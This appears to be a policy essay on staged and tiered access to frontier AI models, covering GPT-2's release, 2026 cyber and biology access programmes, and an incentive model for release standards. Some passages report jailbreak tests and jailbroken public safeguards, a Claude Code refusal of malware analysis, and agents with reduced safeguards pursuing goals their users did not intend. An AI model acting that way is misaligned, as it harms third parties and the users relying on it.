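A staged release should address a question that the developer cannot answer without releasing the model. OpenAI asked sensible questions about GPT-2, but most did not require a public release. Readers in Cornell's study needed only sample stories, and people building detectors needed only sample text. The main question that did require a public release was whether anyone would misuse the model.

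Misuse was the hardest thing for OpenAI to measure. Its tests of credibility and detection produced numbers it could compare across models, but its evidence of misuse was limited to what people chose to write in public.

The number of users a trial needs depends on how rare the problem is. Suppose one person in 1,000 would misuse a model in a way that the developer could recognise. A trial with 50 randomly chosen users has about a 5% chance of including such a person, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 users. A larger trial can also do more harm, so the best size is a trade-off. If the developer picks 50 firms because it trusts them, the chance is below 5%. Such a trial may reveal a lot about the model's quality, but the absence of misuse is almost no evidence that the model is safe for the public.

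Who gets early access also matters. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide this, so that the first users try a wider range of things and auditors need not fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. GPT-2 had enough users because anyone could download the smaller models, but researchers may not have had enough time to study it. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years, and OpenAI left about three months between stages.

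OpenAI did not specify what result would stop the next stage of GPT-2's release. It said in August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change its plans, but it did not say which findings or how much misuse. Readers found the text nearly as credible as real news, detectors fell short of the accuracy that OpenAI thought necessary, and Middlebury's researchers used GPT-2 to produce extremist propaganda, yet OpenAI released the largest model. That may well have been the right decision, given how little misuse anyone had seen, but an outsider cannot tell what evidence would have changed it.

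OpenAI could have promised, for example, to withhold the largest model until a detector was right 99.9% of the time. It would then still have been withholding the model in November, when anyone could download a comparable one from someone else. A developer that sets a stopping rule should therefore also state what it will do if a competitor releases a similar model first.

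## Tiered access by user and by safeguard

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI set up several tiers of access to their models, mostly for cybersecurity and biology. Unlike the stages of GPT-2's release, these tiers can last indefinitely.

### From application to revocation

Anthropic's programme for security professionals is a good example of how a tier works, because the company publishes many of the rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes these steps:

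1. A customer applies through an online portal, either as an individual or for an organisation.
2. Anthropic checks the applicant's identity. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number.
3. The applicant describes its security work, and the higher tiers ask for evidence. A small firm that tests other companies' defences can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, test report or client reference.
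4. The applicant accepts the terms and confirms that it has certain security controls, such as multi-factor authentication. Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems. Using the model to serve customers requires a separate approval.
5. Anthropic loosens the filters that would otherwise block the applicant's work.
6. Anthropic keeps records of use by default so that it can look for misuse, and people review what its automated monitors flag.
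7. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion.

The programme has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits (working attack code). Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic limits each organisation to 75 users in Red Team Access and 25 in Specialized Access, and bans extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in all three tiers.

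The contract can also move some of the burden onto the customer. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an organisation to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and to cover third-party claims if someone uses its access in violation of the terms. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. These terms give a laboratory a reason to watch its own staff, which OpenAI cannot easily do. They do less for victims, since a small laboratory could not pay for the harm a dangerous pathogen might cause.

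In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares Anthropic's checks to those a bank makes before opening an account. The comparison fits the identity check well, but the law requires banks to know their customers and can hold them liable for wilfully ignoring crime, whereas AI developers have mostly written their own rules.

### Chosen organisations: Claude Mythos Preview

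In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, and gave access only to organisations it had chosen. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws and to test their systems' defences. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of words a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens.

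Choosing partners directly is quick, and it can give access to the people whose repairs protect the most users. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it, and the maintainers repaired it. But a company that Anthropic had not chosen could not tell from the announcement what it would have to show to get access.

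Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The company was also adding about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Finding these flaws protects users only once someone repairs them.

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to offer similarly capable models widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to refine those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. This order is sensible because a failure on the weaker model would do less harm. However, Anthropic did not specify in its announcement how often the safeguards could fail.

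### Vetted professionals: OpenAI's specialised models

A week later OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that it had trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the new model would go first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The wider programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, most of whom would get ordinary models with fewer blocks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's much shorter list of partners.

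OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates what each level of access changes. When a user asked for an exploit for a published flaw, the default GPT-5.5 declined and offered a safer alternative. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit but declined to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialised model, built a tool to do that. Nothing in the example request showed that the user had permission to attack the website, so the main protection at that level is OpenAI's judgement of the user.

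In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outside filters from general models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed advanced security requests in an internal test:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
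|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue makes almost no difference in this test because the model still refuses when the filters are off. The test measures willingness to comply more than skill. In another internal test, where models had to find flaws and write reports about them, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the general model.

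OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" in cybersecurity, below its "Critical" level. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* notes that OpenAI's framework governs how capable a model is, not who may use it. Despite the shared rating, one model completes 95% of requests that the other almost always refuses, so outsiders can infer little from the rating about how carefully OpenAI needs to choose each model's users. OpenAI also launched GPT-5.6-Cyber before publishing its system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests.

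OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, follows the same design. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model at launch in April to organisations that were working to improve human health, doing legitimate research, and maintaining strong security and governance. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) records that OpenAI ended the research preview in September and opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide. The update does not mention a test result that led to the change.

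### One model with two levels of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic began selling the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. HLTH (2026) reports that anyone could use Fable 5, which sent certain sensitive questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which had some safeguards relaxed, was available only to Glasswing participants and selected biology researchers.

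Ordinary users lose little under this arrangement. In a test of scientific work reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. But if safeguards are the only difference, someone who gets past them has most of what the restricted version offers. Anyone can keep trying to trick Fable, which was not possible with Mythos Preview because attackers without access could not send it requests.

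This design also lets the developer widen access by allowing the public version to do more, rather than by admitting more people to the restricted version. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update reduced switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the next version also let users look for software flaws, but not develop exploits for them. Customers benefit when fewer harmless questions are blocked, but to judge whether such a change is safe, an outsider also needs to know how many dangerous requests the looser filter lets through.

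Anthropic's October programme combines vetting with adjustable safeguards. All three tiers include Mythos models. Even individuals on paid plans can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to review applications within two days. Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without new approval for the models they already had. A separate programme covers life scientists.

A developer can also restrict what users do with the model without vetting each of them for open-ended use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes one such product, Claude Security, through which business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs.

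OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical, likewise has a public version with less cyber ability. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public can use it for defensive work such as reviewing code, but not for creating exploits. OpenAI first gave Astra's cyber functions to a small group of organisations that it declined to name. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI would extend access to these functions through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse. The later GPT-6 Cyber follows the same design as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

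### What the developer must prove

| Arrangement | Basis for opening the tier | Stated basis for widening it | Detail published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's choice of partners | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | The aim, without a pass mark |
| OpenAI's cyber models | A capability rating and safeguards to match | Better identity checks, limits on use, and monitoring | The areas to improve, without pass marks |
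| GPT-Rosalind | Criteria for applicants | No test result in the September update | The criteria for applicants |
| Fable and Mythos | Filters for the public and vetting for Mythos users | Improved filters and verification of more users | Detailed rules for security applicants and some results for the filters |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stronger safeguards for a Critical model | "The right calibration" and a lower potential for misuse | The aim, without a pass mark |

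The rules for customers are much more exact than the conditions developers set for themselves. A small testing firm knows that it needs two certified testers. But OpenAI could declare this month or next year that Astra's calibration is right, and an outsider could not show that OpenAI was wrong.

Some vagueness is understandable, because a fixed pass mark can become outdated as attackers find new methods, and a developer may not know in advance which result will matter. These are good reasons to revise a test, but they don't explain why a developer couldn't publish its current test and record any changes.

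### The case for tiers

Tiers can give access to the people who will make the best use of a model. When the maintainer of a popular browser fixes a flaw, everyone who updates the browser is safer. An ordinary user who finds the same flaw can usually help most by reporting it to the maintainer.

Vetting can also partly replace a technical safeguard, because it provides information about users that a filter cannot get from their requests alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people ask a model to write an exploit and 100 of them intend to attack someone. If all the requests look alike, a filter that checks only the request must block all of them or none. If vetting turns away 95 of the attackers and 900 of the 9,900 legitimate users, the share of attackers falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,800. The five remaining attackers might be the most dangerous, however, since a government or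 a large criminal group can set up a convincing company.

Vetting users does not stop a model from acting against their wishes, so an honest user's agent can still damage someone else's computer. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from both misuse and misalignment, where the model pursues something its user did not intend. It therefore advises customers to run security work in isolated environments and to have risky actions reviewed before the model takes them.

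A host can also withdraw access to a tier. This works best when misuse takes many requests and the host notices early, and it helps much less if one saved exploit is enough to do harm.

The main drawback of tiered access is that developers gain power over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a source of competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent and data. OpenAI promises to avoid arbitrary choices by using clear, objective criteria, but one factor it weighs is an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security vendor can usually show this more easily than a two-person company.

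### Hard cases

#### A stolen account

Developers use account security to try to stop thieves from taking over vetted accounts and getting access without passing the checks. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 2026. From 15 December, Anthropic requires Defense Access users to have a login method that resists phishing. On that date it also stops accepting long-lived API keys, the codes that let software use an account. Before then, it required customers to replace these keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key would work for a week at most.

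If the thief gets in anyway, the developer has to notice that a trusted user is behaving strangely, which is hard when the user's normal work includes writing exploits. It may be harder still with customers exempt from data retention, since Anthropic lets them use the programme for internal work without leaving the usual records. The exemption protects confidential code, but it also gives investigators less to examine after a theft.

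#### An unaffiliated researcher

The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refused a request to help analyse malware that targeted Claude Code itself, and pointed to the verification programme. An independent researcher in this position can now apply for Defense Access with a photo ID, which is a reasonable remedy if the review is quick. Red Team Access is closed to individuals, regardless of skill. OpenAI is more open here, since approved individuals can get Daybreak Red.

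An independent biologist has a harder time getting access, because OpenAI's biology tier requires a verifiable affiliation and a purpose that fits the institution's mission. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, GPT-Rosalind is available to eligible organisations with business agreements and, through a separate plan, to academic laboratories at US universities. The safety argument for requiring an affiliation is that an institution can supervise experiments, while a photo ID only helps verify identity. But the requirement may also give a careless biologist with a university post more access than a careful one between jobs.

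#### A small open-source maintainer

Volunteer maintainers of widely used programs are ideal users in principle, but may lack both the money and the credentials of a large firm. Glasswing pointed maintainers to a separate application route, and Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Defense Access now accepts maintainers as individuals, but only on paid plans, the cheapest of which requires extra usage credits for Mythos models. OpenAI offers free security scanning to open-source projects and gives selected maintainers conditional access to its tools.

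Maintainers may be short of time more than anything else. If large companies use Mythos to find 200 flaws in a program that one person maintains, giving that person Mythos too might help, but so would paying someone to write and check the repairs. A developer that wants its defensive window to be useful should therefore count repaired flaws as well as approved users.

#### A foreign hospital

A hospital outside the United States that needs help defending against ransomware can apply for Defense Access as an operator of critical infrastructure. But the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons why an organisation may not qualify, including the legal environment where it operates and the risk that someone diverts the model to another use or forces the organisation to hand over access. Even if the hospital improves its password security, it could still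 be refused because of its country's laws.

Access also depends on US government decisions. After the government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A set of US organisations then regained access to Mythos 5 while international partners were still waiting, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

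It might be safer for the hospital to benefit from the model without using it directly. Anthropic allows approved security firms to apply to run the model on a customer's systems, as long as the customer receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a similar OpenAI programme that lets security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in their products and services. This could help many hospitals at once, if they can afford the vendor.

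### Is the model the right thing to restrict?

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) object in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that the ability to attack computers belongs to a whole system, including the model, its scaffolding and the way people use it. A tier that controls only the model may therefore control too little. They accept that restricting models is necessary and gains some time, but think it is not enough.

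In one experiment, researchers planted nine flaws in a small program and had a system look for them using a model with 1.2 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. The full system, which included hand-written search patterns and prepared test inputs, found all nine. Without those additions, the model identified two of the flawed lines and could not trigger any of the flaws.

This supports their point about measurement, that the model should not be credited with the system's score, but it is weak evidence that restricting a frontier model is futile. Conventional tools did nearly all the work, and the researchers acknowledge that they adjusted the system over five versions to find these particular flaws. They also did not test whether a larger model could have found the flaws without this help, which anyone deciding whether to restrict Mythos would need to know.

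Stronger evidence comes from AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better scaffolding. With the same model, success rates on 89 tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the scaffolding. AgentFlow also used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, although this took a week on 192 graphics processors. Tiered access to Mythos would not stop a government or criminal group that could afford this, but it could still stop many people who lack the money or skill.

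Other frontier models may weaken a restriction sooner than scaffolding does. On 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another developer's model had scored 71.4% on expert security tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Riegler and colleagues conclude that this kind of security ability had already spread. It had spread among developers, but how much that helps attackers depends on whether the other developer also restricts its model.

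The objection is therefore a good reason to regulate more than the model, as some newer tiers already do. Anthropic reviews each security product a customer wants to build on its restricted models and does not yet accept products that let the public send the model their own prompts.

Riegler and colleagues also show why a release gate needs a well-chosen test. In a second experiment, small models made 225 jailbreak attempts each on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, two older models. Automated judges counted 61% of the attempts on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude as successes. One researcher read the supposed successes and found usable harmful content in 46% of all the attempts on GPT-4o and in none of those on Claude. By the judges' counts, a gate that rejected every model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both. The zero for Claude rests on one person's reading. Three automated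 graders using a published scoring guide put Claude's rate between about 2% and 12%, but all three found GPT-4o clearly worse.

A better test would measure how much a model adds to what attackers can already do. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that scores a jailbreak zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time. A developer could use the same comparison to decide when to open a tier to more users, since withholding a model's exploit-writing ability from the public achieves little once a public tool can write the same exploits.

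## Does limited access weaken the incentive to meet the release standard?

A developer that can already sell a model to fifty vetted firms may be in less of a hurry to make it safe enough for everyone. This worry rests on five premises:

1. General release is the main reward for building a model.
2. A limited release pays part of that reward early.
3. A limited release does not require the model to meet the full release standard.
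4. Nothing forces a limited release to end.
5. The developer therefore gains less by finishing the work, and is less likely to finish it.

The first four could all be true and the fifth false. If a limited release brings in very little, or if early users make the remaining work much cheaper, the developer still has good reason to meet the release standard. The argument therefore depends on the size of that revenue and those savings, which a simple model can help compare.

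### A simple model

Suppose general release is worth V = 100 to the developer, meeting the release standard costs c = 70, and a limited release is worth T = 40. These illustrative numbers include only the developer's own gains, not users' gains or the losses of people the model harms. V includes what existing customers would keep paying after general release, so a developer that widens access replaces the 40 with the 100.

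Under a yes-or-no rule, the developer meets the standard if V is greater than c. Here it gains 100 − 70 = 30 by doing so, and would get nothing by withholding the model. If the developer can stay in limited release, it meets the standard only if V − c is greater than T. Since 30 is less than T, which is 40, it stays in limited release.

| Case | Gain from finishing (V − c) | Gain from staying limited (T) | Result under a yes-or-no rule | Result with a limited release |
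|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 30 | 40 | General release | Stays limited |
| T is 20 | 30 | 20 | General release | General release |
| Early users' reports cut c to 50 | 50 | 40 | General release | General release |
| c is 120 | −20 | 40 | No release | Stays limited |
| c is 120, but early users' reports cut it to 55 | 45 | 40 | No release | General release |

With the starting numbers, the public loses a model that would have met the standard. But if T is 20, or if early users' reports reduce c to 50, the developer still finishes.

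Limited release looks best when the standard is very expensive to meet. If c is 120, a developer under a yes-or-no rule would lose 20 by meeting the standard, so it never releases the model. It also has no outside users whose reports might make the work cheaper. A developer with a limited release earns 40 in the meantime and moves to general release if it learns enough to bring c below 60.

With V at 100 and T at 40, the limited release stops a developer from finishing only if the cost would be below 100 under a yes-or-no rule and stays above 60 after any learning. At costs below 60 or above 100, the developer makes the same choice under both rules. The gap between 60 and 100 equals T, so a more lucrative limited release discourages more developers from finishing.

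The model omits rivals and assumes all gains arrive at once. Economists have published fuller models of related choices, but this one is enough to show which facts matter.

### Is general release the main reward?

Some investors seem to think limited access is worth much less to developers than public release. In June 2026, when the US government was deciding who could have the newest models, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the situation "hugely bearish" for investors, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Axios explains that investors may value AI companies less if the government delays their most valuable products. One investor's remark is weak evidence, but it is hard to see why a delay would matter so much if selected customers paid nearly as well as the public.

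Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in February 2026, also treats limited release as a poor substitute for full release. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that if a company put security so far ahead of other goals that it deployed models "only in very limited settings", the effect would be similar to pausing development.

Leicht's *Cut Off* gives two reasons why general release may be worth less than people assume. Serving a frontier model takes a lot of scarce computing power, so each new customer is expensive. Wide access also helps competitors distil the model, which means training their own model on its answers. Leicht writes that a developer might have only six months to earn back its research costs before someone distils its model.

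The shortage of computing power supports the worry about incentives. If fifty firms would buy all the computing a developer can spare, opening the model to everyone adds few sales, and T comes close to V. Leicht still sees some value in a larger customer base, because it gives the developer a foothold in new markets and the added demand lets it raise prices.

General release can also cause problems for the developer. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* finds Anthropic's cautious rollout justified, but adds that people apparently jailbroke the public model's safeguards shortly after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the government order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came within days of their launch. A developer that expects such problems should use a lower V. If V is 80, the developer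 in the model still gains 10 by finishing under a yes-or-no rule, but one with a limited release finishes only if c falls below 40.

A developer might even prefer not to sell access at all. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that AI companies may do better by keeping their best models and selling products they have built with them. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that they could use their models for financial trading, which it says earns about $200 billion a year. This is speculation, and an AI company would have to beat trading firms that already use language models. But if it proved right, a yes-or-no rule would not help, because a developer with little to gain from general release would choose no release.

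### What a limited release pays

A limited release can bring a developer revenue, a better reputation, and data about how people use the model. Its staff can also use the model while outside access stays limited. A benefit discourages the developer from meeting the release standard only if the developer would lose it by widening access, so T, the measure of this disincentive, should include only those benefits.

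#### Revenue

Revenue fits this description best, since V already includes the money that early customers would pay after general release. Revenue from the trial may be small at first. The credits that Anthropic gave the first users of Mythos Preview probably cost it less than their face value, but a developer that gives away most of the usage in a trial can still lose money on it. If only revenue mattered, T might then be negative, and the trial would give the developer no incentive to keep access limited.

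Revenue from a limited release can also continue after general release. Anthropic sells Mythos 5 to vetted customers alongside Fable 5, the public version of the same model. If selling the less restricted version to vetted firms adds 15 to what the developer earns after general release, V is 115 and finishing yields 45, so the developer finishes. It has no reason to hold back the public version, although it may never try to make the restricted functions safe for everyone.

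#### Reputation

A company that declares its model too dangerous for the public gets a lot of attention. Fortune (2026) reports that some analysts dismissed the limited releases of cyber models as marketing, though most agreed the cyber risk was real. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* quotes an expert who says organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity".

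A company might want to keep a restriction that earns it admiration, but publicity is usually worth more to a company with something to sell. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus accuses AI companies of repeating a routine of "scare, hype, release" for seven years. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post about the government's preview process, raises a similar concern that a restricted preview makes the eventual public product seem more valuable. Both criticisms weaken the case that a company would want to stay limited. If the publicity raised V above 110, the developer in the model would finish.

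#### Data

A developer keeps what it has learned from early users when it moves to general release, so this benefit should be counted as a reduction in c, not as part of T. Data gives the developer a reason to keep access limited only if it expects to collect that data in future and could not collect it from the public. A wider release would usually produce more data, though perhaps less from experts.

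#### Internal use

A developer's staff can use a model regardless of how many outside customers it has. Internal use therefore makes no difference to the comparison unless outside customers compete with staff for the same computing power. Suppose they do, and general release would reduce the value of internal use by 35. The developer would then withhold the model even under a yes-or-no rule, because finishing yields only 30.

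A rule against limited release does not remove this reason to stop early. A release gate also does not address the danger of internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before deployment does nothing to catch models that misbehave during training or while staff use them.

### How much easier is the standard for a limited release?

A limited release must still meet a standard, though usually a lower one than a general release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. At every stage, the company considers whether its protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and the access it will have.

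The effect on incentives depends on what the developer spends money on to pass the earlier review. Suppose it spends 15 to open a limited release. If the 15 pays for filters that general release would need anyway, only 55 of the 70 remains, and the developer would gain 45 by finishing instead of 40 by staying limited. But if it spends the 15 on checking the identities and contracts of fifty firms, the whole 70 remains and the developer keeps the release limited. Vetting can be an excellent way to make a small release safe, but most of that work does not help prepare the model for general release.

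A developer can also make general release easier by limiting what the public version can do. Fable 5, for example, sends sensitive requests to a weaker model. Anthropic released it after internal tests and attacks by outside testers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An Anthropic manager described the model's filters as "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. With this routing, Anthropic could offer most of the model's capabilities to everyone without first finding a way to answer every dangerous question safely. Such filters lower V because some customers get worse answers, but they may lower c by much more.

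### What might end a limited release

Developers often say that a limited release is temporary without promising when it will end. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the US government, and O'Brien reports that the company called this a step towards "broader availability in the coming weeks". Such a forecast is useful to customers, but it doesn't oblige the company to do anything if the wider release is delayed. The government had also requested the restriction, so OpenAI could not have ended it simply by finishing its own safety work.

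A company can have enough reason to widen access without a deadline. Google announced no date for general release when it restricted Gemini 4 Argon in September (BOL News, *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*). About two weeks later, it opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). It also extended access to Argon's successor from selected cybersecurity experts to paying subscribers (Hindustan Times, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*).

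One such reason is that frontier models age quickly. Google dropped Argon from its Gemini app about seven weeks after the first limited release, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). The two weeks of restricted access took up more than a quarter of that time. A developer that waits much longer may finish the safety work just as customers lose interest in the model.

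Ageing can make a developer hurry, but it can also remove the incentive to finish, so slow learning can cancel much of the benefit of a trial. Suppose early users' reports cut c from 70 to 50 but take so long to arrive that V falls from 100 to 85. Finishing then yields 35, so a developer that still earns 40 from its limited release keeps the release limited. If T has also fallen by 15%, to 34, the developer finishes, but gains only 1 by doing so.

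Leicht expects access to new models to widen in steps, first to defenders, then to carefully vetted firms, and then to the public through restricted products. He expects everyone to get practically unlimited access to a model only after the next generation has entered the same process. Each limited release would end, but another would already be under way, so the public would always be using an older model. A time limit on each limited release would not change this if a new model arrived every few months.

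### Can early access make finishing more likely?

Early users can lower the cost of meeting the standard. Google gave Argon first to vetted cybersecurity experts and said it would gather their feedback before making the model widely available, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. BOL News adds that Google planned to use the feedback to strengthen the model's safeguards. Feedback of this kind could lower c from 70 to 50. However, the main early result Google reported was a flaw testers found in hospital software. That is a good reason to give the model to defenders, but it is little evidence of how well the safeguards work.

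*Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, a LessWrong post, describes its proposed restriction as a "small speed-bump" before general release and an extra incentive for companies to build robust safeguards.

This is consistent with the five-premise argument because the two make different comparisons. A developer that would otherwise release its model to everyone without meeting any standard gains nothing by spending 70 on safeguards. If it must start with selected customers and meet a standard before going further, it gains 60 by meeting the standard. Under a yes-or-no rule with the same standard, it would gain 100. A limited release can therefore strengthen a developer's incentive compared with having no gate, but weaken it compared with a yes-or-no rule.

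Karnofsky provides some evidence that a gate can make a company do safety work. Anthropic's earlier policy required strong protection against jailbreaks that would help people make chemical or biological weapons, and he believes the company would not have achieved this without something like the policy. Researchers developed new classifiers partly because of the policy, and engineers had to build them into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decided who should get exemptions, and worked with the companies that offered the models on other platforms.

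This coordination is part of c, and it helps explain why a company might not do the work without a reason to hurry. But Karnofsky thinks most of the pressure came from everyone at the company knowing that the goal was public and that its leaders supported it. Missing the goal would be embarrassing, and a manager could object to anything that put it at risk. If he is right, a developer with a limited release can keep much of the same pressure by publishing a clear goal for general release. In the model, embarrassment would work like a penalty for staying limited. A penalty of more than 10 would bring T below 30, and the developer would finish.

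Karnofsky worked on this policy himself, so he knows it well but isn't neutral. He also admits he is unsure whether the protection against jailbreaks deserved all the effort it got, which matters because a strong incentive to meet a standard is only as useful as the standard itself.

### When the developer can lower the standard

So far, the developer could get general release only by meeting the standard. But developers mostly write their own standards and can rewrite them. Suppose the developer could lower its standard enough to release the model at a total cost of 65, including lost trust, staff who resign in protest, and whatever safety work the weaker standard still requires.

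| Option | Developer's gain |
|---|---|
| Withhold the model | 0 |
| Meet the original standard | 100 − 70 = 30 |
| Lower the standard | 100 − 65 = 35 |
| Stay in limited release | 40 |

Under a yes-or-no rule, the developer lowers the standard, because 35 is better than 30. When limited release is also an option, the developer keeps access limited, because 40 is better than 35. Limited release can therefore reduce both the incentive to meet a standard and the incentive to lower it. In this example, the public does not lose a safe general release, because the developer would not have provided one anyway.

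The protection is modest because, with these numbers, a limited release prevents a developer from lowering its standard only if lowering it costs between 60 and 70. If it costs 50, the developer lowers the standard under either rule. If it costs more than 70, a developer under a yes-or-no rule meets the original standard, while one with a limited release keeps it limited. A developer could also lower the standard for the limited release by admitting customers it has barely checked.

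Karnofsky describes the temptation from inside Anthropic. Most people read the company's old policy as requiring it to protect the weights of more capable models against theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach that level of capability within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development or doing something just as drastic. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable decisions.

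In the model, this resembles a case where c is 120 and lowering the standard costs 65. Under a yes-or-no rule, a developer would lose 20 by meeting the standard and gain 35 by lowering it. Withholding the AI model, as supporters of a strict rule may expect it to do, would earn it nothing. Karnofsky concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He had a motive to favour this conclusion, since he was explaining why Anthropic had dropped the stricter commitment, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

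In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI agree with Anthropic that commitments no one will follow in practice are worse than honesty about the company's limits. But they think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because the commitment meant that releasing them would do more damage to its reputation. A public promise can therefore protect a standard even if the company might break the promise, as long as breaking it would damage the company's reputation enough.

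How much a company stands to lose by lowering a standard depends partly on whether anyone can tell. Anthropic activated stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. When the evidence is this unclear, a company can decide that a model is just below a threshold, and outsiders will struggle to show that the decision is wrong.

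According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, several companies' frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. A company that does this can say it followed its policy, which probably makes the decision less embarrassing.

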